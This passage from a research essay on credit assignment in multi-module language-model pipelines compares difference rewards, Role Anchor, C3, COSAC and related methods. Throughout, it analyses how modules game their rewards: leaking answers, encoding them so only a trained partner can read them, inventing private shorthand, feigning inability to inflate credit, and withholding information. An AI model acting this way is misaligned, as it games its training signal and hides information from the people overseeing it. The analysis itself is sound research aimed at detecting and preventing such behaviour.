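Credit that fails to prevent absorption can still help a designer notice it. When the decomposer in the example starts leaking, the pipeline's score rises from 0.30 to 0.55, which looks like progress, but the solver's difference reward, measured against the copying program, falls from 0.30 to 0.05. Ben-Gal and Tong proved that a designer cannot tell from the pipeline's scores alone which module matters.

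A low difference reward does not prove absorption, since a solver that is merely bad at its job can have the same one.

| Pipeline | Score with its solver | Score with the copying program | Solver's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest decomposer, working solver | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Leaking decomposer, copying solver | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Honest decomposer, very weak solver | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

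The two scores behind the difference are more informative than the difference itself, so a trainer that stores only the final credit loses information. If the copying program scores 0.50, the answers must already be in the sub-questions. If it scores 0, the solver is contributing little because it seldom succeeds, and the designer needs a better solver.

The meaning of low credit also depends on the default. Suppose the designer replaces the solver with its own untrained version instead of a copying program. The solver's credit could then fall because the decomposer has learned to ask simpler questions that even an untrained model can answer, which is what a decomposer should do. Simpler questions don't raise a copying program's score unless they contain the answer, but using that program as the default can miss absorption. If the decomposer hid its answers in a code that only the trained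 solver could read, the program would score 0 and the solver would get credit for the full 0.55, more than it received for doing its job.

Sampling error is a smaller problem. With 200 test questions and separate runs for the two scores, the estimate of the leaking solver's credit would have a standard error of about 0.05, which is easily small enough to distinguish a credit of 0.05 from one of 0.30. A designer who saw the solver's credit fall that far while the pipeline's accuracy rose would have good reason to read the sub-questions.

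## Credit for the assigned contribution only

A module's credit can depend on its role only if the formula separates the role's effects from the module's other effects. A solver may succeed because the decomposer split the question well or because the decomposer planted a name, and a difference reward adds the two effects together. The assigned contribution is the effect that comes through the role, which here is the effect of splitting the question.

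### Counting only permitted effects

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to train an agent on some consequences of its actions and not others. In one example, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long path earns a reward of 1 and taking the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An agent trained on the ordinary reward pushes the person into a river and takes the short path.

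Farquhar and colleagues instead score every action as if the person were still on the path. Pushing the person in then gains nothing, so the agent has no incentive to do it and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent can still respond by taking the short path.

The general form of this score is a path-specific objective. Let $Z$ be the part of the world that the agent should not use as a means, $a$ an action and $\bar a$ a default action. Up to a constant, the score of $a$ is the reward that would follow if the agent took $a$ but $Z$ had the value it would have had under $\bar a$. Farquhar and colleagues list deliberately separate roles among the reasons for excluding a path, as when a judge has to apply the law without regard to political consequences.

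There seems to be no published test of this idea on a language-model pipeline, but it is easy to adapt on paper. Divide the decomposer's message into $q$, the way it splits the question, and $\ell$, any answers it gives away. The default message passes on the original question, $\bar q$, and gives away nothing, $\bar\ell$. If $R$ is the expected terminal reward, the decomposer's difference reward has two parts:

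$$R(q,\ell) - R(\bar q,\bar\ell) = \big[R(q,\bar\ell) - R(\bar q,\bar\ell)\big] + \big[R(q,\ell) - R(q,\bar\ell)\big].$$

The first bracket is the assigned contribution and the second is the gain from leaking. The trainer estimates the assigned contribution by replacing each planted name with a reference and running the solver on the edited message. For example, "Which counties are located near Pecos County, Texas?" becomes "Which counties are located near #1?"

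The table applies this to the invented pipeline, in which the solver scores 0.10 when it gets only the original question.

| Decomposer's message | Score as written | Score after editing | Difference reward | Assigned contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good split, no planted names | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Good split, planted names | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Planted answer, no useful split | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

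The difference reward is higher for both kinds of leak than for the honest message, while the assigned contribution is higher for a good split, whether or not the message also contains names.

This credit therefore removes the incentive to leak but does not discourage leaks. Cao and colleagues' decomposer put answers in 13% of its sub-questions before any training, and this credit would not lower that rate. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar limit in a simulated recommendation system. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the change but did not stop it, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever the system showed them. Even random recommendations shifted their preferences somewhat.

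### Deciding what may pass

Someone has to decide which parts of a message belong to $\ell$. This is easy in Farquhar and colleagues' examples, where the person's position is a separate variable. It is harder for a sub-question, which is a single piece of text in which the same words can both divide the question and give away an answer. The name "Imperial" may have to stay because it is in the user's question, while "Pecos County" must be removed. A hint that the Eiffel Tower was the centrepiece of a world's fair could be either kept or removed.

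For MuSiQue, the trainer can look up the intermediate answers in the dataset and search each message for them. Most practice questions don't come with intermediate answers, so another language model would have to judge each message, and its mistakes would carry over into the credit. Neither method would reliably find an answer hidden in the order of the sub-questions.

The replacement also has to be independent of what the decomposer leaked. If an editing program turned "Pecos County, Texas" into "a county in west Texas", part of the leak would still reach the solver, and the decomposer would earn credit for it. Farquhar and colleagues require this independence in general, because a replacement value that depends on the agent's action restores the incentive they want to remove.

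They also warn that experiments alone generally can't identify path-specific effects that unfold over several steps. A simulator helps, given some further assumptions. A pipeline that communicates only in text is close to a simulator, since the trainer can edit a message and rerun everything after it. But in a long pipeline, one reply may combine a permitted effect with a forbidden one, and the designer would then have to divide that reply too.

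### SHARP's bonus for useful delegation

SHARP, the planner-and-worker system from *Who Deserves the Reward?*, avoids classifying text. Its planner earns a bonus when its workers turn out to be useful:

$$\text{bonus} = \lambda_{\text{plan}} \cdot \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \max(\text{credit}_m, 0).$$

$M$ is the set of workers in the run, $\text{credit}_m$ is worker $m$'s difference reward, and $\lambda_{\text{plan}}$ sets the size of the bonus. The planner's full reward is 0.9 times the sum of the shared terminal reward and the bonus, plus up to 0.1 for valid tool calls.

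Suppose $\lambda_{\text{plan}} = 1$ and the planner gets no bonus when it uses no workers. If it answers correctly alone, it still gets the shared reward and earns 0.9 in total. If it delegates to one worker whose reply is needed for the correct answer, it earns up to 1.9. If the answer would have been right without that reply, the worker's credit is zero and the planner earns at most 1.0.

This bonus can make delegation worthwhile even when it lowers accuracy. If the planner is right 55% of the time alone and 30% of the time with a worker, delegation lowers the shared reward by $0.9 \times 0.25$. If the worker's reply is decisive in 25% of runs, the bonus offsets exactly this loss. In practice, only about 13% of SHARP's sub-agents had positive credit, so with $\lambda_{\text{plan}} = 1$ the bonus would offset an accuracy gap of roughly 13 percentage points.

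The bonus rewards useful delegation, but the planner's role is not always to delegate. SHARP's prompt instructs the planner to answer directly when a task needs no tools, and on such tasks the bonus conflicts with that instruction. The bonus also works only because SHARP's planner writes the final answer. If the planner has already found the answer, it will usually still answer correctly without the worker's reply, so the worker earns no credit. In Cao and colleagues' pipeline, the solver answers last. Removing the solver would leave no answer, so a solver that merely copied a planted name would get full credit and the decomposer would receive the bonus.

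### Role Anchor

Cao and colleagues put the role into training through the prompt. Their penalty, Role Anchor, uses the role utility $u$, which measures how much more likely the role prompt makes each token than a neutral prompt does. The trainer computes $u$ for the five tokens the current model considers most likely, the set $C$, and subtracts their average:

$$\bar u(h,v) = u(h,v) - \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{v' \in C} u(h,v').$$

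Subtracting the average removes any shift that is the same for every token, since such a shift says nothing about which tokens the role favours. The penalty is the squared difference between this value in the current model, $\theta$, and in a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, averaged over tokens and positions $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{role}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{1}{|C_t|} \sum_{v \in C_t} \big(\bar u_\theta(h_t,v) - \bar u_{\text{ref}}(h_t,v)\big)^2\right].$$

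Training then maximises the terminal reward minus $\lambda$ times the sum of the modules' penalties.

For example, suppose the decomposer's next token must be either "#1" or "Pecos". Before training, it chooses "#1" with probability 1/3 under the neutral prompt and 2/3 under the role prompt, so $\bar u$ is $+\log 2$ for "#1" and $-\log 2$ for "Pecos". If training makes it choose "Pecos" 95% of the time under both prompts, the role prompt no longer has an effect, and the penalty at this position is $(\log 2)^2 \approx 0.48$. But the penalty would miss planted answers that became more common under both prompts while the role prompt's effect on the odds stayed the same.

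That loophole did not open in the experiments. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Measure | Terminal reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Reader pipeline: accuracy | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Reader pipeline: follows altered passages | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| Decomposer pipeline: accuracy | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Decomposer pipeline: sub-questions containing an answer | 0.596 | 0.143 |

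The reader became much more faithful to its passages, but its accuracy was 0.067 lower. The decomposer lost far more accuracy, because 86% of its gain disappeared along with the planted answers. Role Anchor preserved both modules' behaviour but did not improve it, since they ended almost exactly where they had started, with the reader at 0.86 for following altered passages and the decomposer at 0.14 for planted answers.

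In separate trials of different penalty strengths, the reader did best with a weak penalty. Setting $\lambda = 0.02$ raised its score on altered passages from 0.75 to 0.90 and gave the best accuracy, while stronger penalties lowered accuracy without making the reader more faithful. For the decomposer, planted answers declined almost steadily as $\lambda$ rose from 0.05 to 1, but accuracy dipped at intermediate strengths and partly recovered at the highest. Cao and colleagues suggest that only a strong penalty forces the decomposer to find an honest way of splitting questions. The recovery may be partly due to chance, since the main experiment gave a lower accuracy at the same strength.

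Cao and colleagues also argue that the penalty redirects learning instead of suppressing it. They define a drift direction as the average weight update of the unpenalised model during its worst drift. The penalised decomposer's updates had a similarity of $-0.06$ to this direction, compared with $+0.50$ for the unpenalised one. However, the penalised decomposer's successive updates were almost unrelated to each other, with a similarity of about 0.07, and a model that was learning very little would produce the same pattern.

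The method's main limit is that it can only preserve what the starting model already does with its role prompt. Before fine-tuning, the reader followed altered passages 65.9% of the time with the role prompt and 58.0% with the neutral one, so anchoring to that model would have preserved only a small effect. Fine-tuning on examples raised the score to 86% and gave Role Anchor something worth preserving. Cao and colleagues recommend comparing the two prompts before training and rewriting the role prompt if it makes little difference.

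The decomposer's neutral prompt still asks for references such as "#1" and mainly leaves out the worked examples and the ban on writing answers, so the penalty protects the effect of those examples and that ban, not the whole job description. The penalty also requires trainable weights and token probabilities, so a designer can't use it on a module available only through a company's interface.

### Separate rewards for each module

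A module can have its own reward function without the reward depending on the module's role. *Optimas*, by Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), learns a local reward for each component. The trainer samples two outputs from a component, runs the rest of the system several times from each, and labels the output with the higher average final score as better. A language model learns to predict these labels, and its predictions become the component's reward. As the other components change, the trainer collects new comparisons to keep the local rewards accurate.

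This saves many full runs, and Optimas improved on strong alternatives by an average of 11.92% across five systems, including product recommendation and medical analysis. But it rewards a component only for its usefulness to the system. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, maximising a component's local reward gives the same solution as maximising the system's reward with the other components held fixed. In the invented pipeline, a leaking message scores 0.55 and an honest one 0.30, so Optimas would label the leak as better and train the decomposer to leak.

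#### Paying a reader to abstain

A method called Divide and Cooperate does build the roles into its rewards. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, use it to train a searcher, which gathers documents, and a generator, which either answers from them or abstains. Let $s = 1$ if the documents are sufficient to answer the question, $v = 1$ if the generator abstains and $a = 1$ if its answer is correct, with each being 0 otherwise. The rewards are

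$$r_{\text{searcher}} = s(1 - v), \qquad r_{\text{generator}} = s\,a + (1 - s)\,v.$$

| Documents | Generator | Searcher's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Answers correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Answers wrongly | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Answers, correctly or not | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Abstains | 0 | 1 |

A generator that ignores inadequate documents and recalls the right answer gets no reward, whereas under a shared reward it would receive the full amount. The searcher keeps its reward when the generator misreads good documents, but loses reward when the documents are too difficult for the generator to use.

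In the experiments, the reward for the role was weaker than the formula suggests. To save computation, Park and colleagues counted the documents as sufficient if one of them contained the expected answer or if the generator's own answer was correct. A generator that answered correctly from memory therefore received the same reward as it would have for abstaining, and the searcher received a reward for documents that lacked the answer. Abstaining was still the better choice when the generator was unsure, because a wrong guess earned nothing.

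Rewarding modules for their assigned roles need not reduce accuracy. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the system answered an average of 47.2% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, while the best alternatives answered 45.6%. Rewarding the searcher for correct final answers instead lowered the average by 1.6 points. Rewarding it for sufficient documents, whatever the generator did with them, lowered the average by 2.2 points, although much of that came from an 8.8-point drop on a single benchmark.

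The reward for abstaining also led the generator to refuse to answer from difficult but adequate documents. Park and colleagues countered this by adding irrelevant documents to sufficient ones during training, so that the generator practised answering from messy evidence. Without this step, average accuracy was 2.6 points lower. They turned abstention off for the benchmark tests and did not report whether the generator would follow an altered passage, so the results show that answers improved but not that the generator followed its documents more faithfully.

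#### A language model as coach

In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) use a larger language model, which they call a coach, to score every action from 0 to 10. They give the coach the agent's role, input and output, along with any results from its tools. Unlike a final score, this method, MAPPA, can assign blame to a particular agent. For example, if an analyst in a data-science pipeline fails because a file is missing, the coach is instructed to blame the agent that should have saved the file rather than the analyst.

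The coach can also recognise overstepping. One analyst was supposed to apply a model that another agent had trained, but it tried to train a new one instead. The coach gave it a very low score and called this a severe misunderstanding of its role. But the analyst's code would have crashed anyway, so the example doesn't show how the coach would score an agent that overstepped successfully. On mathematics problems, the coach is instructed to judge both whether the agent performed well given its role and how much its output helped the whole system, and a planted answer does badly on the first criterion but well on the second.

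Training may give usefulness even more weight, because it adds the scores of later actions to those of earlier ones. If the later actions include those of other agents, a planner that loses 0.2 for planting an answer still gains overall when the solver's score rises by 0.25.

MAPPA raised a three-agent team's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 49.2% to 66.7% and the data-science pipeline's success rate from 50.0% to 66.7%. Each result comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run, and the data-science test had only 24 attempts. Li and colleagues compared the trained teams with untrained ones, not with teams trained on a shared reward, so the gains don't show that scoring by role helped.

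### Withholding information

A designer can also make it hard for a module to overstep its role, whatever the reward, by withholding the information it would need to do so. In Park and colleagues' system, the generator receives the question and the retrieved documents but not the searcher's reasoning or queries, so even a searcher that can already produce the answer can pass it on only by finding a document that contains it.

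Cao and colleagues' decomposer took its planted names from passages that it arguably did not need for splitting questions. If only the solver had been given the passages, the decomposer could have drawn only on its memory. Their test without passages took them away from the solver too, so it does not show what would happen if only the decomposer lost them.

Such limits on inputs can reduce accuracy when a module has legitimate uses for the information. Li and colleagues repeated their mathematics experiment with the first agent seeing the problem and each later agent seeing only the previous agent's output. Accuracy on the AIME was 37.5% rather than 49.2% before training, and 43.3% rather than 66.7% after training. Limiting inputs also cannot remove what a model has memorised, so a reader that answers from memory needs a different remedy.

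For planted answers, the designer could place the editing program between the two modules. The solver would then never see "Pecos County", so leaking it would earn nothing even under shared reward. Any program accurate enough to calculate the assigned contribution could do this, and it would be simpler than changing the credit. But the program's mistakes would then harm the deployed pipeline's answers. If the designer uses the program only to calculate credit, its mistakes affect only training, and the finished pipeline can run without it.

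### Combining a role term with counterfactual credit

Crediting a module only for its assigned contribution removes the gain from leaking, while a role penalty discourages leaks directly. Under shared reward or an ordinary difference reward, the penalty has to outweigh the 0.25 that leaking adds in the invented pipeline. With credit for the assigned contribution only, leaking adds nothing to a good split, so even a very small penalty makes the honest message score higher. Being able to use a smaller penalty could matter for Role Anchor, because its stronger settings may also prevent legitimate learning.

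C3 could supply the credit if the trainer removed any planted answers from the sampled messages before running the solver. The solver could learn from the same runs, so it would practise answering sub-questions itself even while the decomposer was still leaking answers. This might help it become good enough for the pipeline to score higher without leaked answers than with them. If it never became that good, the designer would have to accept a score of about 0.30 instead of 0.55.

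No published experiment appears to have trained a pipeline this way, but parts of the idea exist. Park and colleagues run the generator on the evidence available before and after each search, and reward the search by the change in $r_{\text{searcher}}$. This is a difference reward calculated from a role-specific score instead of the final answer, although it divides credit among one module's searches rather than among modules.

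*Roles with Rails* (Ge and Guo, 2026) presents SERO, a system that combines credit with explicit rules about roles. SERO adds agents to a team and removes them, using leave-one-out credit to judge which are useful. It keeps a change only if the score improves and the team still satisfies five rules, which include covering the required skills and keeping an agent responsible for the final answer. The rules can ensure that a team has a reviewer, but not that the reviewer carries out the review. SERO changes the team's membership and prompts, not the models' weights. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it scored 5.5 points above the best alternative, but with Qwen3-8B it scored 0.7 points below a fixed team.

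The decomposer experiment proposed earlier could test the combination with three more versions: credit for the assigned contribution alone, a weak Role Anchor with ordinary counterfactual credit, and the two together. If the reasoning above is right, the rate of planted answers should stay near its starting level in the first version, rise in the second and fall in the third. A rise in the first version would suggest that the editing program was missing leaks. A person could check this by reading the edited messages.

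## What counterfactual credit costs

Training on counterfactual credit usually takes more computation than training on a shared reward, because the trainer has to work out what would have happened otherwise. It can rerun the pipeline with something changed, or estimate the result from runs it already has.

### Counting the runs

Under shared reward, a single run gives every module its reward. Leave-one-out credit, which is the difference reward with each of $n$ modules removed in turn, adds $n$ runs. Exact Shapley values need a score for each of the $2^n$ possible teams. A trainer can estimate them by sampling $m$ orders of joining, which takes up to $m \times n$ runs because each order builds the team one module at a time. For every message it credits, C3, the method that tries out alternative messages, needs as many runs as the number of alternatives times the number of continuations.

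| Method | Runs for $n$ modules | 3 modules | 10 modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | $1 + n$ | 4 | 11 |
| Exact Shapley | up to $2^n$ | 8 | 1,024 |
| Shapley, 20 sampled orders | up to $20n$ | 60 | 200 |
| C3, 4 alternatives with 4 continuations each | $16n$ | 48 | 160 |

Sampling orders is pointless for three modules, since there are only eight teams to score. For ten modules, sampling cuts the work by about four fifths, but the credits become estimates. The exact calculation also takes less computation when many teams cannot run. In HiveMind's share-trading pipeline, only 49 of the 128 possible teams could run.

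C3's count looks worse than it is because its 16 runs per module credit four different messages, while the other rows credit the messages of one run. Leave-one-out credit for four runs would take 16 runs with three modules and 44 with ten. Group training also multiplies the counts in the other rows. Zhang points out that GRPO with groups of eight needs eight times as many runs per question, which would bring exact Shapley values for ten modules to 8,192 runs.

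Large commercial systems far exceed these sizes. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.6 can coordinate up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps, whereas Zhang finds that academic studies mostly use runs of 10 to 100 steps. Leave-one-out credit for 300 sub-agents would require 300 counterfactual runs for each original run.

### Rerunning only what comes after

A counterfactual run can reuse every message before the one being changed. If the trainer changes the seventh message in a chain of ten modules, it keeps the first six messages, and only the last three modules have to run again. Suppose C3 credits all ten modules, using four alternative messages per module and four continuations per alternative. Rerunning the whole chain each time would produce 1,600 messages. With reuse, the trainer generates 40 alternatives and $16 \times (9 + 8 + \dots + 0) = 720$ later messages, or 760 in all. For a chain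 of three modules, reuse cuts the total from 144 messages to 60.

Chen and colleagues saved even more when they trained a Reasoner and an Actor with C3, because four solutions shared each plan. C3 generated two plans and eight solutions per problem, or 10 messages, while the eight separate runs of MAGRPO and MAPPO took 16. The table gives each method's training tokens in millions.

| Team | C3 | MAPPO | MAGRPO |
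|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner and Actor | 120.0 | 191.9 | 213.6 |
| Reasoner, Actor and Verifier | 418.4 | 616.1 | 703.1 |

With two agents, C3 used 37% fewer tokens than MAPPO, almost exactly the saving expected from the message counts. It used 44% fewer than MAGRPO, a larger saving probably in part because MAGRPO's training collapsed and its messages ran on to the length limit. With three agents, C3 used 32% fewer tokens than MAPPO and 40% fewer than MAGRPO. The two rows come from different training schedules and length limits, so the increase between them does not show how many tokens adding a Verifier requires.

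Because plans are shared, the Reasoner learns from two plans per problem instead of eight. A trainer also cannot extend the arrangement to long chains, because branching in two at each of ten modules would produce 1,024 final answers.

### When credit costs extra

SHARP, the planner-and-worker system, uses more compute than its shared-reward baseline because it makes extra runs solely to calculate credit. After eight ordinary runs per question, it makes further runs with one worker masked. *Who Deserves the Reward?* measures this extra compute by varying the share of workers that receive the calculated credit, while the rest get a credit of zero.

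| | No workers credited | All workers credited |
|---|---|---|
| Training time per batch | 684 seconds | 1,345 seconds |
| Tokens per question after training | about 9,100 | about 8,300 |
| Accuracy on MuSiQue | 47.00% | 50.76% |

Full credit almost doubled the training time. The masked runs do not depend on each other, so the trainer can run them in parallel. Running them one after another would have increased the time further. The trained system used about 9% fewer tokens per question, which the paper attributes to credit discouraging tool calls that add nothing.

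The tokens saved per question make up for the extra training computation only if people use the system enough. SHARP trained for 180 steps on 64 GPUs, so if each step handled one batch, full credit added about 33 hours, or 2,100 GPU-hours. If one GPU generates 1,000 tokens per second, it could generate about 7.6 billion tokens in that many GPU-hours. At 800 tokens saved per question, the system would have to answer about 9.5 million questions to save that many tokens. Fewer questions would justify the extra training for a designer who also valued the gain in accuracy.

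CCPO, the method from *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, also adds runs. The Solver's four solo attempts per problem add four messages to the eight in the joint runs and double the number of answers to check from four to eight. Checking a number against an answer key takes almost no effort, but the extra checks could make up most of the total expense if each score required a long set of software tests or a person's judgement.

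Counterfactual credit takes far fewer runs as a warning sign than as a training signal. Testing a solver against the copying program on 200 questions takes 200 extra runs, while CCPO's solo attempts on 7,500 training problems add 30,000 runs per pass through the set.

### How many runs a reliable credit takes

More runs also make each credit less noisy. For C3, Chen and colleagues derive how much the credit of a given message varies from one set of continuations to the next:

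$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{A}) = \frac{\sigma^2 k^2}{B\,(k-1)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of alternative messages, $B$ is the total number of continuations shared equally among them, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the terminal reward after a given message. If the pipeline succeeds 60% of the time, $\sigma^2 = 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Four alternatives with four continuations each then give a variance of

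$$\frac{0.24 \times 16}{16 \times 3} = 0.08,$$

so a credit is typically off by about 0.28. That is too much to identify a plan that raises the success rate by 0.10. Reducing the typical error to 0.05 would take 512 continuations for this one comparison. Training can tolerate much noisier credits because it averages over thousands of questions, but a designer who wants to know whether one particular message helped cannot rely on that.

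The formula contains no term for the number of modules. In six workflows with 2 to 10 messages, Chen and colleagues measured between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted noise. A longer pipeline is still a problem if the total budget stays the same. Eight runs divided among five separately credited messages leave fewer than two alternatives for each on average, so some messages have nothing to be compared with.

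Giving every message the same budget does not fix this either. Chen and colleagues sampled four opening messages for each problem and continued each one four times. They split the continuations into halves, ranked the messages by each half, and used the rank correlation between the halves to measure the credit's reliability.

| Workflow | Reliability | Variance of the messages' true values | Noise variance |
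|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 2 agents | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| 2 agents, two turns each | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, 2 parallel solvers and integrator | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Chain of 3 agents | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Chain of 5 agents | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Chain of 10 agents | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The noise roughly doubled between the shortest and longest chains, while the differences between the messages' true values shrank by a factor of about 25. In the ten-agent chain, the opening module only restates the problem, and one restatement leads to a correct answer about as often as another. Under Chen and colleagues' model of the noise, matching the two-agent chain's reliability would take about 230 continuations of each restatement instead of four.

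Length alone does not explain the decline, since reliability was much higher for two agents taking two turns each than for a chain of three. The figures cover only opening messages in untrained teams, and modules near the end of a long chain may be easier to credit.

Unreliable credit does limited harm when a module's usual messages are all about equally good, because the module has little to learn. But the same module might occasionally solve the whole problem in its restatement. If that raised the success rate from 0.30 to 0.55, C3 would detect the improvement far more easily than one from a slightly clearer restatement. In a long pipeline, credit may therefore be too noisy to improve an early module's assigned work but still clear enough to reward it for taking over another module's work.

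### What a rerun has to restore

C3's guarantee depends on a record of tool outputs, stored memory and decisions about which module acts next. For each tool call, Chen and colleagues also require the input, software version and side effects. A new plan may lead to a search that isn't in the record, so the trainer also needs the same version of the search index.

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, tested how well a coding environment can be restored. The study is about switching language models partway through a task, but it uses the same procedure as a counterfactual rerun. After an agent tried to fix real software bugs, Gonuguntla started a fresh copy of the environment, repeated the agent's commands up to a chosen point, and let either the same model or a different one continue. Of 11,702 repeated commands, 99.99% returned the same success or error code as before. Restoring this kind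 of environment is therefore practical, though repeating the commands takes time.

After a change, however, the recording of later steps was almost useless. When Gonuguntla switched models 30% of the way through a run, the new run matched only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps before diverging. Changing one message from a module is a smaller change than switching models, so those percentages may not apply to credit assignment. But they show why a trainer should not change one message and keep the recorded replies to the original.

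Reruns often differed from the original even when no message was changed. Gonuguntla set both models always to choose the most likely token, which should make reruns identical. The smaller model's reruns still differed from the original in more than 90% of cases, and the larger model's in about half. The two models used different compression formats, and Gonuguntla attributes the differences to how the software ran each one. A different ending in a single rerun is therefore weak evidence that the changed message caused it.

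In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) traced a similar problem to rounding. While a model writes, it stores the results of its calculations on the earlier text. If a trainer later feeds the same text back as a new prompt, the model repeats those calculations, possibly in a different order, and the results differ slightly. Matteson took solutions to school mathematics problems, replaced single tokens at points where the model had been nearly undecided, and calculated each token's credit from new continuations. One pass resumed from the stored results, a second repeated the first exactly, and a third fed the text back in.

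The repeat changed whether a token's credit was positive, zero or negative in 9% to 23% of cases, depending on the model and settings. Feeding the text back changed this 14 to 28 percentage points more often. Most of these changes were to or from zero, and the errors averaged about zero. Training that averages many credits should therefore be largely safe, but a method that picks the most important tokens would often pick different ones. Matteson removed the disagreement by using software that does the arithmetic in the same order however it groups the requests, though it ran somewhat more slowly.

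Matteson lists C3 among the methods that assume text can restore a run exactly. This assumption should cause fewer problems for C3, because it replaces whole messages, which the next module reads as new prompts even in the original run. There is no half-finished calculation to restore. Rounding can still vary with how the software groups requests, which adds to the noise.

### Estimating credit from ordinary runs

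COSAC does not score counterfactual runs. Deshmukh and colleagues fit its additive reward model with a single regression on runs that training has already produced. To credit a module's action, they run the later modules from that action and from alternatives, then use the model to predict the reward of each result. These continuations still take computation, but no one has to score their answers. The method is therefore most useful when scoring takes a lot of work. On mathematics problems with an answer key, it would save little of the computation that C3 uses.

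COSAC loses C3's guarantee of being right on average. Suppose two modules each choose metric or imperial units at random, and the answer is correct only if the choices match. Each choice succeeds half the time, so a model that adds a separate amount for each module's choice gives every choice the same value. The second module should get $+0.5$ for matching the first and $-0.5$ for not matching, but it gets zero either way, and more data would not correct this.

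Deshmukh and colleagues show that adding terms for pairs of actions lets the method credit these interactions. Ten modules with five kinds of message each then need 50 amounts for single actions and another 1,125 for pairs. Someone also has to decide which features of a message define its kind. If the features omit whether a sub-question contains an answer, the regression cannot credit that choice correctly.

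Longer pipelines also make COSAC's credits noisier for early modules. The bound on the noise from simulated continuations grows with the square of the number of later modules and is inversely proportional to the number of continuations. With the same number of continuations, the bound is about 20 times as large for the first of ten modules, which has nine after it, as for the first of three, which has two. Even so, in a simulated task with 16 modules, where the researchers knew the true credits, COSAC's average squared error was 30 times lower than that of shared credit.

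Ben-Gal and Tong study systems in which several agents propose answers, a router chooses one, and only the chosen answer earns a reward. This is common after deployment, when users rate only the answer they see. To credit an agent, the trainer needs to know how the system would have done without it. Ben-Gal and Tong show how to estimate this without generating new answers, from the runs where the router happened to choose another agent, with more weight on rare choices.

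Suppose a router chooses the first agent's answer 80% of the time and the second agent's 20% of the time. To estimate the reward the second agent would have received alone, the trainer multiplies its reward by five when the router chooses it and records zero otherwise. If the second agent is always right and receives a reward of 1 each time, the estimates average $0.2 \times 5 = 1$, which is correct. But each estimate is either 5 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2. This method avoids extra runs but makes the estimates much noisier, and it fails if the router never chooses the second agent.

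Some pipelines stop working when a module is absent, so removing a module has no meaning without a default to put in its place. Ben-Gal and Tong therefore offer another definition of removal, which averages the reward over what the absent module usually writes. A regression can learn this average from ordinary training runs by predicting the reward with some modules' outputs hidden. With limited data, though, it has the same difficulty as the small critic that ranked plans much less accurately than C3 did.

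Since credits of this kind leave the average update unchanged, their only benefit is less noise. They help only if they remove more noise than estimating the credit adds. This is more likely in larger teams, where other agents cause more of the variation in the reward. Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments on school mathematics problems fit this pattern. With nine agents, those trained with a credit based on removal learned faster than those trained with shared reward, and training remained stable at twice the learning rate. With three agents, there was no clear difference in training between the methods.

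## How a module can raise its credit without doing its job

A module's difference reward rises if the pipeline does better with the module or worse without it. Suppose a solver succeeds 60% of the time with a planner and 40% without one, and the planner's behaviour then changes in one of three ways.

| Planner | Score with planner | Score without planner | Planner's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
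| Splits questions better | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Plants answers | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Makes the solver depend on it | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A planner that puts answers in its plan has left its role, but its credit is correct because the pipeline answers more questions. A planner that makes the solver depend on it earns the most credit, although the pipeline is no better. Only the second case is gaming. Better measurement can prevent gaming, but it can't stop correct credit from rewarding absorption. A trainer that stores the pipeline's scores with and without the planner can tell the two cases apart.

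### Making the pipeline worse without the module

A planner could produce the last row by using a private format. For example, it might switch from writing "In what year did the Eiffel Tower open?" to writing "Y: ET". The solver learns to read this shorthand and gradually loses its ability to handle ordinary questions. It still succeeds 60% of the time with the planner, but does much worse when the default forwards the original question.

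Ordinary policy-gradient training does not reward the planner for this. The trainer compares messages the planner might have written for the same question. The score without the planner is the same for all of them, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the planner's average update unchanged. Some training set-ups remove this protection.

If one model plays both planner and solver, it can raise its credit by doing worse without a plan. This can happen when the trainer maximises the difference between the score with the planner and the score without it, and lets the weights change both. Lowering the score without the planner by 10 points then earns as much credit as raising the score with the planner by 10 points, so the model could learn to reply "I cannot answer without a plan" whenever it has none. The trainer can prevent this by treating the score without the planner as a fixed number.

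Selecting modules by credit can also favour dependence. The solver's adaptation to a private format may begin by accident, but a designer who keeps the planner with the highest credit would choose the last planner in the table over the one that splits questions better. Systems that repeatedly drop or rewrite low-credit agents could have this effect even if no training update does. The remedy is to keep a change only if it improves the terminal reward, as SERO does.

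Memory that lasts from one question to the next gives a module a direct incentive to withhold information. Suppose two questions both require the year 1889, and a search module finds it while the team works on the first. The module can save the year in a shared notebook or send it only to the solver.

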